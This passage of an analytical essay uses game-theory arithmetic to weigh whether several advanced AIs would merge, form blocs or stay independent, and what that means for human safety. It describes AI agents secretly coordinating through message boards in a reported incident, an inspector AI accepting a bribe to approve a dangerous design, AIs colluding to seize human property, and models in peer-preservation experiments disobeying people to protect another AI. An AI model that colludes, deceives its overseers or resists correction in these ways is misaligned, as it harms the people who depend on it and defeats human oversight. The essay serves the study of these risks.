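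The critic's point is correct as far as it goes, and Barnett partly concedes it, since he relies on people to stop the process rather than expecting it to stop by itself. He also assumes that steady improvement in ability has steady effects. In the earlier example of two AIs on the brink of war, a binding union was worthwhile only if it used up less than the 10 units that fighting would waste. Suppose a reliable union would use up 20 units today, and that amount falls by 2 units a year. For the first five years, the AIs have no reason to unite to avoid that war, but after that they do. Observers could predict this change by tracking the falling amount, but not by watching only for actual unions.

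The Hugging Face incident is a small test of whether people notice AI coordination in time and act on it. According to OpenAI, agents were leaving one another notes by mid-May, and an internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced it to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. Early in July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and fixed the flaws it had found, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise how much the messages mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. The coordination developed over two months and left plenty of evidence, as Barnett would expect, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the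 attack ended.

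## Would the process end in one union, rival blocs or many independent AIs?

Two AIs that would both gain from a binding union only have to agree with each other. With three or more, a union of all of them must also give every smaller group at least as much as that group could get by leaving. Sometimes no division of the gains can do this, even when any two of the AIs would benefit from uniting.

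### When two AIs can leave out a third

In game theory, the "core" is the set of divisions under which no group, in this case a group of AIs, can make all its members better off by leaving.

Suppose three AIs, A, B and C, are equally strong and want the same prize, worth 1. Any two can seize it from the third, and it is still worth 1 if all three share it. An equal split gives each of them about 0.33. A and B can do better by leaving C out and taking 0.5 each. C can then offer A 0.6 to change sides and keep 0.4 for itself. B, which now has nothing, can offer C 0.5 to abandon A. Every deal leaves some pair with a reason to make a different one.

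A little arithmetic shows that no clever division avoids this. If the shares are a, b and c, each pair must already be getting at least 1, or it will leave. Adding up the requirements for the three pairs gives

(a + b) + (a + c) + (b + c) ≥ 3, so a + b + c ≥ 1.5.

There is only 1 to share, so the core is empty.

Now suppose that fighting the excluded AI is very destructive, and that the three would have 1.6 to share if they avoided it. An equal split gives each about 0.53. Any two then have about 1.07 together, which is more than the 1 they could seize, so no pair gains by leaving. Unequal splits are also stable as long as no AI gets more than 0.6, since that would leave the other two with less than 1.

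If any two of three equal AIs can seize everything, a union of all three is stable only if a fight would destroy at least a third of what they could have shared. More generally, if any k of n equal AIs can seize everything, a union of all n is stable only if a fight would destroy at least 1 − k/n of the total.

| Number of equal AIs | Number needed to seize everything | Share a fight must destroy for a union of all to be stable |
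|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% |

In the earlier example, a union was worthwhile for two AIs on the brink of war because fighting would destroy 10% of what remained. The same loss would not hold three AIs together if any two of them were sure to defeat the third. The waste of war is therefore a weaker argument for a single union than the two-party case suggests.

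The example may exaggerate how tempting it is to leave, because it assumes that A and B can trust each other after they defeat C. If each fears that the other will turn on it next, A might prefer to keep C in the union to help it resist B. But if A and B can bind themselves to each other, they do not need C's protection.

### How early deals produce blocs

If bargaining among the AIs has an empty core, then whatever deal they make, some group of them would do better under a different one. They would change partners indefinitely only if they could always leave their current ones. Once two AIs, A and B, have merged, a third AI, C, can no longer tempt either of them away.

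This makes an early merger valuable, even when an equal split among all three would have been stable. In the case where peace among the three is worth 1.6, suppose A and B merge before talking to C. The merged AI can seize 1 by force, while C gets nothing without a deal. Avoiding the fight adds 0.6. If the two sides share that equally, the merged AI gets 1.3 and C gets 0.3. A and B then have 0.65 each for their goals, instead of the 0.53 each would get from an equal three-way split. All three still end up in one union, but C joins later and on worse terms. Each AI has a reason to hurry into a merger, perhaps before it has properly checked its partner.

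With four AIs, the result may be two blocs. Suppose that any three can seize everything, worth 1, while two against two is a stalemate that leaves each pair with 0.45 after spending on weapons. A and B merge first and try to recruit C. They can offer C up to 0.55 and still do no worse than in the stalemate. D can offer C at most 0.45, so it will lose an open auction. But if C and D bind themselves to each other before A and B can complete a deal, neither pair can recruit anyone from the other. C and D might manage this if they had similar designs and could inspect each other more quickly.

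Countries can leave their alliances. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary for more than thirty years before the First World War, then joined the other side in 1915. If AIs could not leave their blocs, those blocs would be harder to break up than any human alliance, so the balance between them might last longer.

The two blocs could still unite, which would save the 0.1 they spend on weapons. But they would face the same obstacles as any two evenly matched AIs, and Dai suspected that merging might stop at two groups because no third party would be left to verify the final merger. Two blocs are therefore a plausible stopping point, though a shift in power between them could restart the process.

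### When one AI can defeat the rest

In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when a leading AI could defeat its rivals outright. Their model uses three lengths of time. AT is how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, DT is how long a rival needs to set up a defence, and LT is how far the rival lags behind the leader. An attack permanently disempowers any AI that has not finished its defence. The leader can attack after AT, and the rival is safe after LT + DT, so the leader wins if

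AT < LT + DT.

Suppose the leading AI needs 20 days to complete an attack and its rival needs 10 days to build a defence. If the rival starts 15 days behind, its defence won't be ready until day 25, so it loses. If it starts only 5 days behind, its defence is ready on day 15 and both AIs survive.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as uncertain. In one example, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with a few days' uncertainty about each, and the leader has about a 0.3% chance of winning. If the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 and the defence 3, the leader is almost certain to win.

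Defending a computer system may take longer than attacking it, though this view is tentative. If a system has 100 unknown flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is only a 1% chance that they find the same one. The defender becomes reasonably safe only after finding and repairing most of the flaws. With enough investment it might do so, so the advantage may shift towards defence as both sides spend more.

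In this model, only the timing of attack and defence matters, so whether AIs improve steadily or in a late burst makes no difference. Bostrom thought a late burst would help the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the pattern of improvement would matter if victory depended on each AI's capability at the time of the attack, which seems a more realistic assumption.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the AIs decide whether to attack. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60, and a failed attack at 50. It should attack if its chance of success is above 20%. If retaliation and lost trade reduced the value of failure to 0, it should attack only if its chance is above 60%. They expect the leader would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty.

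An AI that does not know whether it is ahead also takes a risk by preparing an attack, because a more advanced rival may strike first and find it undefended. Having more rivals makes an attack less attractive, because the attacker must divide its resources and defeat all of them. If it had an independent 80% chance of defeating each of four rivals, its chance of defeating all four would be only 41%.

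| Condition | Favours one superintelligence | Favours several |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to attack | Short | Long |
| Time needed to defend | Long | Short |
| Leader's head start | Long | Short |
| Penalty for a failed attack | Small | Large |
| Knowledge of who is ahead | The leader is sure | Nobody is sure |
| Number of AIs | Few | Many |

The model leaves out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this using Fearon's explanations for war, arguing that the leader could accept a rival's concessions and attack anyway. They think that reasons for the leader to keep an agreement, such as large gains from trade, would tend to favour a multipolar outcome.

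That is true of agreements that leave the AIs separate. But if five AIs completed their defences in time, the outcome would be multipolar under the model, even though they could still merge the following year. Most of the conditions in the right-hand column would do little to prevent that merger.

Uncertainty about who is ahead may be an exception. It discourages attacks when the AIs cannot bargain, but makes it harder for them to agree on terms when they can. Keeping AIs ignorant of one another's strength might therefore delay both conquest and union, but also make some wars more likely.

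### Why competition might preserve many AIs

Natural selection has operated for billions of years without producing a single species that displaces all the others. Organisms have limited energy, so one that uses more for speed has less for armour or offspring. As a successful species becomes more numerous, predators and parasites that specialise in attacking it have more to eat, which reduces its advantage.

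Something similar could happen among AIs. Suppose each copy of a leading AI earns 12 units a year when such copies are rare. Its earnings fall by 1 unit for every tenth of the world's computers that run the leading AI, because rivals put more effort into exploiting weaknesses that all the copies share. Each copy of a less capable AI earns 7 units, however common it is. The leading AI spreads until it runs half the computers, at which point copies of both earn 7 and neither AI displaces the other. If either AI grew beyond its half, stronger competition would restore this balance faster. Not every mixture is stable, and in some the AIs' shares would rise and fall in cycles.

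A large enough advantage in general intelligence could overcome this effect. If the leading AI earned 20 units when rare, it would still earn 10 after taking over every computer, and the weaker AI would disappear. Humans can't outrun tigers or outswim dolphins, but they can build cars and submarines. If a more intelligent AI can always copy a less intelligent one's strategy and also has other strategies of its own, the less intelligent AI has no safe niche.

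A more intelligent AI might not always be able to displace its rivals. Extra intelligence uses hardware and energy, so further improvements may eventually cost more than they earn. Some advantages also depend on position. A brilliant adviser can learn everything a president knows and still be unable to give orders to the army, and an AI that owns the only mine for a rare metal keeps its advantage even if a cleverer AI understands the business better. An AI with greater general ability also need not be better at every task. However, general-purpose AI models have displaced many specialised ones in recent years, which is some evidence against relying on specialisation to preserve many independent AIs.

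Even if the world still needs specialists, they might all belong to one mind. A human body contains liver cells, neurons and immune cells that do very different work, but none of them can live and reproduce independently. A powerful AI might likewise create a specialist for every task and keep control of the specialists' goals and resources. Whether independent AIs survive would then depend on what is lost when a mind becomes part of a larger one, which is sometimes called the internalization gap.

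Suppose a group of independent research AIs would produce discoveries worth 100 units a year. A single AI running the same researchers as subordinates would produce only 97, because it would steer them all towards ideas it already found promising. If the independent AIs spend 5 units a year on bargaining and defending themselves against one another, they would gain 2 units a year by merging, but if they spend only 1, they would lose 2.

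If the gap is zero, independence has no competitive advantage. Any disadvantage of remaining separate, however small, would then favour a single mind, and strong enough competition would eventually eliminate the rest. Weaker competition might allow slightly less efficient separate AIs to survive, just as small family businesses survive beside large companies. Better communication could favour either outcome, because it makes both merging and trading easier.

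Biology is better evidence about conquest than about union by agreement. Wolves and deer cannot make agreements, so the survival of both is little evidence of what they would do if they could. Cells did unite to form animals, but the cells in an animal's body normally descend from one fertilised egg and share nearly all their genes. This resembles the growth of a copy clan more than a merger of rivals. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply most of their energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside another kind of cell. They show that unrelated organisms can permanently combine, although life as a whole has not merged into one organism.

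### Three ways to end open-ended competition

If many independent AIs do survive, competition might keep taking the world in a direction that almost nobody, AIs included, would have chosen. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* His example is the spread of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, which tended to win fights over land.

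Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban harmful practices that give their users an advantage. Independent powers could coordinate strongly enough to do the same without a government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each power could safely ignore its competitors. He finds it hard to see how such a future could be avoided without at least one of these.

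This gives a rough lower limit on how likely an evolutionary future is. Assadi does not defend particular numbers, but suppose we put the chance of no world government at 70%. If there is none, we put the chance of no strong coordination at 70%, and if both are missing, the chance of no strong defensive advantage at 80%. The chance that all three are missing is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 39%.

It is only a lower limit because a world government, for instance, might fail to stop harmful competition.

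A world government in this sense would be a singleton, whether people or AIs ran it. The other two conditions could leave several independent powers in place. On Assadi's account, a multipolar world could avoid endless competition, though its critics sometimes treat such competition as the only alternative to a singleton.

Small communities have coordinated without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered places. They drew lots for starting places and moved to the next one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They watched one another and enforced the rules themselves. Coordination would be harder for AIs if one could hide its cheating on a remote computer, or if a single violation could destroy the others before they responded.

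Assadi suggests that parties to a treaty could put money in escrow, where a third party holds it and pays it out only if they comply. If an AI could gain 10 units by cheating and had a 50% chance of being caught, a deposit of more than 20 units would make cheating unprofitable on average. This would work only if the AI could not seize the deposit, even after growing stronger.

He is less confident about "treaty bots", robots that rival powers would build together to enforce an agreement, because one side might secretly sabotage the design. In a 2015 programming contest that illustrates the risk, competitors had to hide a deliberate flaw in a program for nuclear inspectors, which was supposed to confirm that an object was a real warhead without revealing its design. The winning entry subtly changed how much data the program compared, so that an object containing very little nuclear material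 could pass. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping the real ones.

A builder more skilled than the inspectors could presumably hide something worse in a treaty bot. Better inspectors might find it, but Assadi thinks it is too early to be very confident that future technology will favour transparency over deception. His doubts apply equally to a joint successor.

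Strong defence would remove much of the need for a treaty. Before long-distance sailing, some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because no farmers could reach them. Weapons can have a similar effect. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

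Secrecy can also be part of a defence. The United States would find it hard to prove, without revealing something that would help an attacker, that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack. An AI that relied on hidden backups might stay out of a union if joining meant letting others inspect them. Assadi mentions cryptographic methods that might one day prove such facts without revealing anything else, which would weaken this reason to stay out.

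Strong defence affects a union in two opposite ways. It stops a few members from leaving and seizing everything as easily, so fighting doesn't have to be as destructive for a union of all to be stable. But it also makes a union less useful, because AIs that are safe on their own don't need protection from one another. They might still merge to save on trade or to settle new territory together, but they could take their time and refuse bad terms.

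Distance helps defenders too, and it makes a single mind harder to run. A message to Mars can take about 20 minutes, which would feel like two weeks to an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person. The rulers of many sailing empires waited longer for messages. At a million times human speed, the wait would feel like 38 years. Even then, an AI on Earth could send an agent that shared its goals and let it act alone. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so an AI there would have to make nearly all its own decisions. Assadi points out that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another.

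These barriers would not prevent AIs on Earth from uniting before they spread into space. If they had not united by then, it might become impossible to bring all their descendants under one authority.

### Would a union last?

Assadi observes that a world government might rule for a million years and then break up into competing states. A million years is a small fraction of the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable. A union that binds its members today may also fail to bind whatever they become in the distant future.

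The claim that AI could make a society stable for billions of years has sometimes had little support. Holden Karnofsky used it in a series of essays, but in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* he called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel to support it, rather than a detailed technical report.

Riedel later developed the argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed, AGI would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursued almost any chosen set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They say much less about how likely such an agreement is.

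Past governments have fallen to invaders and rebels, or changed course when their leaders died. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. A union covering the whole world would have no foreign enemies, its AIs would not have to die, and police and soldiers that shared its goals would not join a rebellion. However, ageing may have done less to end past regimes than it seems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years if nobody aged.

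Digital storage would let the union preserve its goals exactly. Suppose it keeps three copies of a piece of information, each with an independent 1% chance of being corrupted. If it uses the version that most copies agree on, the chance of an error falls to about 0.03%. More copies reduce the chance further, and storing them in different places protects against local disasters.

Preserving a goal is easier than making sure AIs keep following it. AIs have to learn about new situations, which could gradually change what they value. To guard against this, the union could restart an unchanged copy of an early AI before each important decision and ask it what the original goal required. It could also show several copies the evidence in different orders, to check that the order didn't affect their answer. In an extreme case, it could forbid any inquiry that might lead AIs to question the goal.

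A union of former rivals would find it harder to interpret its founding terms than an institution with a single purpose would. If it restarted the AIs that had negotiated the original treaty, they might disagree about what a clause meant, just as they would have when they signed it. A merged AI would avoid this problem if it began with one clear goal. A federation would need a judge whose rulings all its members had agreed in advance to accept.

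Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also assume that the institution is far stronger than anyone who might oppose it. That could be true of a merged AI or a strong joint enforcer, but not of a federation whose members kept most of their own weapons.

They consider the arguments about storage and resisting weaker opponents solid, but are less certain that AIs could be given the right goals and kept from drifting away from them. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, barring an encounter with aliens. They are also unsure whether concentrating power would make the whole world vulnerable to a single computer attack, which a more divided world might survive.

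The union would not have to be so stable at the start. Suppose its chance of breaking up is 0.1% a year during the first century, and better safeguards halve that risk every century. It would then have about an 82% chance of never breaking up. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, the union would have only an even chance of lasting seven centuries. Its long-term survival therefore depends mostly on whether it keeps reducing the risk, which it might fail to do if its members disagreed about new safeguards.

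If a union broke up, the same incentives could lead its successors to unite again before long. If, in any given century, separate powers had a 10% chance of uniting and a union had a 1% chance of breaking up, the world would be united about 91% of the time. This assumes the successors could still reach one another. If they had already scattered among distant stars, one break-up might be permanent.

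## Does starting with several AIs protect people for long?

Several independent AIs can protect people in ways that one AI can't, but most of this protection lasts only while the AIs stay independent. If they later unite, people might still be better off than if there had only ever been one. That depends on how much of the world's resources people need, and on whether the AIs all went wrong in the same way.

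### How rivals might protect people

*Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, takes the United States constitution as its model. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post responding to it, the book predicts that a variety of AIs would let us recreate the constitution's checks and balances.

Suppose one of five equal AIs secretly builds a weapon, and each of the other four has an independent 50% chance of noticing. The chance that all four miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, while a single overseer would miss it half the time. The other AIs have good reason to look, since the weapon threatens them too, and they would understand what they found better than people would. They also control four-fifths of the world's hardware, so they have a fair chance of stopping the first AI even if they notice late. If one AI ran everything, a single undetected flaw in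 its goals could ruin the future.

An AI that discovers a rival's plot against people might ask for a share of the gains instead of raising the alarm, if the plot doesn't endanger it. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs whose goals conflict with ours would side with each other, even if their goals also conflict with one another's. The usual answer to this worry, which the post also describes, is that people could give each AI a reason to betray the others, because the AIs' goals probably conflict and they owe each other no loyalty. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* raises a similar possibility, in which the AIs restrain one another effectively but act towards people like an unchecked government.

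### Could people rely on the AIs' own law?

*Prefer Law To Values* (Hanson, 2009) describes how people might be safe among AIs that care nothing for them. Hanson asks us to imagine having to leave our country and choose another. Most of us would look for somewhere we could prosper without much fear of being robbed or killed, rather than read surveys of what the inhabitants value. If we were retiring, we wouldn't even mind much whether the locals needed our skills, and Hanson thinks we will be like retirees once robots are vastly more capable than we are. We would produce little that anyone wanted, but we would still own property, and the economy would be so rich that our "retirement income" could keep us in comfort.

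The robots would have to respect our property. Hanson hopes they will need some law to keep the peace among themselves and will use the same law with us, but he doesn't claim that they will. His argument therefore depends on the AIs needing law at all, on that law covering people, and on people still owning something when their labour loses its value. He accepts that even ordinary immigrants might vote to overturn the law, or revolt if they were unhappy enough.

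Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), gives a reason AIs might not exclude people from the law. Alaska's non-federal property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take it all, and easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He proposes giving AIs property rights so that they have the same reason to leave people's property alone.

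His main evidence is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized crops from the peasants. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, according to the figures he gives in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse.

How strong the fear of being next must be to protect people depends on how much they own. If people own 10% of the world's property and five equal AIs own 18% each, seizing everything and dividing it equally would give each AI 20%. That gain of 2 points is worthwhile only if the seizure adds less than ten percentage points to each AI's risk of later losing its whole share. If people owned just 1%, an added risk of one percentage point would be enough to deter the AIs. People would therefore be safer with a modest share than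 a large one, which fits Hanson's picture of a comfortable but unimportant retirement.

In the same interview, Filan objected that AIs might distinguish between those who do useful work and those who don't, so a useful AI would have nothing to fear from a law that took property only from the useless. Assadi replied that today's useful AI will be obsolete tomorrow, in the same position as people are now, so it would be foolish for it to help establish such a rule. He anticipated the reply that constant upgrades might save AIs from obsolescence, and asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answered that AIs are probably much easier to modify than brains. If he is right, an AI that expects to be upgraded indefinitely has little reason to protect the obsolete.

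*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also supports rights for AIs, but for a different reason. It argues that under present law, people and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering the other. If AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, the two sides could profit from a long series of small deals, and each would have something to lose by attacking. Assadi points out that this argument assumes AIs will want to hire people. Such trade could protect people while their work is worth buying, but Assadi's own argument is meant to apply after that too.

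### No law, or law without people

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai quoted Hanson's retirement passage and replied that AIs able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws among themselves. In that case, trying to preserve human institutions for the AIs to inherit would probably be futile.

This reply is strongest against a full merger, which leaves a single agent with no other AI to sue. It is weaker against a federation with a joint enforcer, since the members would still own separate property and need rules about it. But they could write rules that cover only themselves, as *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* argues in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon. A farmer who takes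 eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and two AIs could likewise rob people and still trust each other, particularly if they could inspect each other's minds.

The supplement also imagines a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let them make decisions by running across a board. Nobody could say exactly how the human residents would take over, but few people would expect the mice to stay in control. The comparison leaves out some advantages that people have over mice, such as being able to read a contract or hire a lawyer. A baby can inherit and keep a house without these abilities because adults care about babies and look after their property, but Hanson's argument was supposed to work without relying on anyone to care.

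There is some historical precedent for law that covers only the powerful. In 1884 and 1885, European governments that had often fought one another met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. No African ruler took part. The rules helped keep the peace among the Europeans but didn't protect the people whose land the governments were claiming.

Assadi replies that conquerors have usually taken less than everything. The British in India left some royal houses with their lands until 1948. Total seizure made sense for the conquerors most plausibly, among the cases he knows of, in nineteenth-century Tasmania, where the settlers found no authority they could negotiate with. He infers that people would be in most danger if a powerful and separate society of AIs suddenly confronted them, and in much less danger if many kinds of AI gradually joined organisations that included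 people. His argument therefore depends on slow progress. In January 2026, he put the chance of an explosive burst of self-improvement in AI software at 5–10%.

Assadi's own example of the Cherokees counts against his argument. They had treaties with the federal government and had taken up more modern farming, but Andrew Jackson's administration expelled them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racism and a shortage of police to keep settlers out. He argues that the expulsion badly hurt the United States because other tribes stopped trusting its offers, but even if seizing the land was a mistake for that reason, the Cherokees still lost it.

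Assadi accepts that AIs will probably coordinate better than people do, but he doubts that their coordination problems will disappear. He says that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that an AI that must judge its partners by their past behaviour has to take note when one of them robs somebody. But this protects people only while the AIs cannot make binding commitments to each other. A binding union could guarantee each member's property, so members could help rob people at no added risk to themselves, and even the 1% in the earlier example would be worth taking.

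### Would the AIs leave people out?

Yudkowsky (2022) makes a broader claim in *AGI Ruin*, one that doesn't depend on property or law. He argues that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity. To make a deal, each superintelligence must be able to work out what the others will do, perhaps by reasoning about their code. People can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't take part in such a deal.

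He applies this to plans that use one AI to check another. Suppose an AI with a secret goal of making staples designs a microscopic machine, and an AI with a secret goal of making paperclips inspects the design on people's behalf. The designer can commit itself to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves a dangerous design. If the inspector can verify this commitment, it approves. The designer could also hide code in the machine for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. A capable enough inspector would find the code and understand the offer.

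The inspector might not need to be very sure that the plot will succeed and the designer will keep its promise. Suppose half the universe is worth 50 units to the inspector, and an honest report gets it 1 unit from people. If it loses nothing more when the plot fails, it does better by approving as long as it thinks there is more than a 2% chance of getting its half. If it would lose a further 10 units when the plot fails, the required chance rises to about 18%.

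Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the AIs can trust each other, people can't join in, and none of the AIs wants to include people. The AIs must also lose little by leaving people out, which depends on what people still have to offer.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputes that AIs could trust each other, at least early on. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects the first powerful AIs to be messy systems that can understand each other only by watching behaviour and using much the same tools as people. If he is right, the inspector in the example couldn't verify the designer's commitment and would take a risk by relying on it.

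Christiano also thinks that checks between AIs don't have to depend on the AIs' goals. Developers can train many versions of an AI inspector and keep adjusting towards those that find convincing faults in other AIs' proposals. An inspector that took a bribe to approve a flawed design would score badly whenever someone else found the flaw, so training would tend to eliminate such inspectors. This works for faults that people can recognise once an AI has pointed them out, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that every inspector keeps quiet about. Christiano acknowledges that he may have misunderstood this part of Yudkowsky's argument, which may have been aimed at cruder plans.

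Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less about the long run. Christiano agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running somewhere. He objects that Yudkowsky assumes, without argument, that considerations that matter eventually also matter from the start. So even if both are right, checks between AIs could work for several years and then stop.

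### What a temporary balance is worth

Suppose the AIs have a constant 10% chance each year of consolidating into a single decision-maker. The chance that they are still independent after t years is then 0.9ᵗ, which is 59% after five years and 35% after ten. The 10% is only illustrative, because nobody knows the real yearly chance. The table shows the results for other yearly chances.

| Yearly chance of consolidation | Still independent after 5 years | After 10 years | After 50 years |
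|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | Almost 0% |

If the AIs have a 1% chance each year of losing their independence, they might keep it for most of a person's life, but at 10% they are almost certain to lose it within 50 years. Protection lasts only if the yearly chance is tiny or keeps falling, as it might if the AIs' defences improved or they settled far apart.

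The chance could also rise. If it started at 2% and doubled every year, the AIs would have a 49% chance of still being independent after five years but only an 18% chance after six. After three years without a merger, observers might conclude that the balance was stable just before it became very unstable. Calendar years may also be the wrong measure, since AIs that think a thousand times as fast as people could fit what seemed to them like centuries of negotiation into the first year.

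*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, argues that advanced AI will shift power between countries so quickly that no unstable balance can last long. It gives rough odds of 17% for one nation gaining lasting control, 25% for a lasting multipolar outcome, and 58% for an existential catastrophe. These odds are one person's guesses, and the post's examples of how a multipolar outcome might last are more useful. In one, the nuclear powers build a single superintelligence together to serve all their governments. In another, AIs enforce a treaty that stops any nation from taking over the others. The post calls these outcomes multipolar because several nations keep their influence, but by Bostrom's definition, the joint superintelligence would be a singleton, and so would a strong enough enforcer. In these examples, independence gives the nations time to agree on a union they can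 accept.

Christiano suggests that aligned AIs could also use such a period to advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AIs are, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken, such as badly protected computers or cheap hardware. If aligned AIs have already secured the computers and bought the hardware, an unaligned newcomer will grow more slowly.

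Suppose people need ten years to learn how to build AIs they can trust. At a 10% yearly chance of consolidation, they have a 35% chance of finishing in time. If AI assistants double the speed of the research, it takes five years and the chance rises to 59%. Halving the yearly chance of consolidation instead would raise the chance of finishing in time to 60%. But if faster AI progress doubled the pace of both research and consolidation, the chance of finishing in time would still be 35%. Extra time is therefore most useful if people can speed up safety research without also speeding up the AIs' ability to unite.

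Delaying a merger is also risky, because independent AIs might go to war. A 2% chance of catastrophic war each year means about an 18% chance of at least one over ten years. People who expect to do nothing useful with the extra time might prefer a quick merger on decent terms.

### One chance or five

A multipolar start could also help people after the AIs have merged. Suppose any AI has a 30% chance of being aligned with people. If there is only one, people have a 30% chance of getting the future they want and a 70% chance of getting nothing. Now suppose there are five, each with an independent 30% chance, and they merge with equal weights, so that each AI's goals receive a fifth of the world's resources. The chance that at least one is aligned is

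1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

| Aligned AIs | Probability | Share for people's goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0% |
| 1 | 36% | 20% |
| 2 | 31% | 40% |
| 3 | 13% | 60% |
| 4 | 3% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 100% |

Having several AIs leaves people's average share at 30%, the same as with one AI, but makes it much less likely that people receive nothing.

For most human wants, this would be a great improvement. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and everyone who has ever lived has lived on a small part of that. If people could get 90% of what they want from a fifth of the world's resources, then with five AIs they would get at least 0.83 × 90%, or about 75%, of what they want on average, compared with 30% with one AI.

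Some people want more than this. Dai replied to Hanson that even if many people survived in retirement, most of the universe's potential would probably go to waste. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible might value each extra galaxy as much as the last, and so would be indifferent between one AI and five. Someone who thinks anything less than a majority share is worthless should prefer one AI, since the chance that at least three of the five are aligned is only about 16%.

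The same calculation applies to Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences. If each had an independent 30% chance of being aligned, the chance that none would want to include people would be less than 0.1%. If each had a 1% chance, the chance that none would want to include people would be 82%. His prediction is therefore much more convincing to someone who believes that alignment is very hard, or that if alignment fails, it will fail for all the AIs together.

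The AIs might well fail together, because developers read the same research, train their models on much of the same text and hire each other's staff. Suppose the standard training method has a 25% chance of working well. If it does, each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned; if not, each has a 10% chance. Each AI's overall chance is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%, as before, but the chance that at least one of the five is aligned falls from 83% to 56%. If they always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 30%, and having five AIs would give no more protection than having one. The peer-preservation experiments are a small warning, since models from several competing companies sometimes disobeyed people to protect another AI.

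Unequal power also weakens the protection. Suppose one AI has a weight of 60% in the merger and the other four have 10% each. The chance that at least one is aligned is still 83%, but the chance that people's goals get at least a fifth of the resources drops to 54%. People's average share also falls if making an AI safe makes it weaker. If each aligned AI had half the weight of each unaligned one, that share would be about 20% instead of 30%.

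An aligned AI might also find it harder to join a merger. Dai noted that a corrigible AI is difficult to merge with one that won't accept human correction. So he argued that developers who want their safe AI to stay competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. Otherwise the four unaligned AIs might merge and exclude the only one that would have represented people's interests.

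Having more AIs also makes it more likely that at least one is actively hostile to people rather than indifferent. If each of five AIs has an independent 5% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one is hostile is about 23%. With a fifth of the world's resources, a hostile AI could cause enormous suffering, just as an aligned one could make people very happy. Anyone who fears that suffering more than extinction might reasonably prefer one AI to five. The risk would depend heavily on whether the other parties to the merger could rule out the worst uses of a member's share.

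### When an AI's goals are nearly right

So far we have assumed that an AI is either aligned or not. Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are fragile, and that a future shaped by a powerful enough AI with slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless to us. If only a very precise match counts as aligned, a 30% chance that each AI is aligned may be far too high. At 1% each, the chance that at least one of five independent AIs had the right values would be only about 5%.

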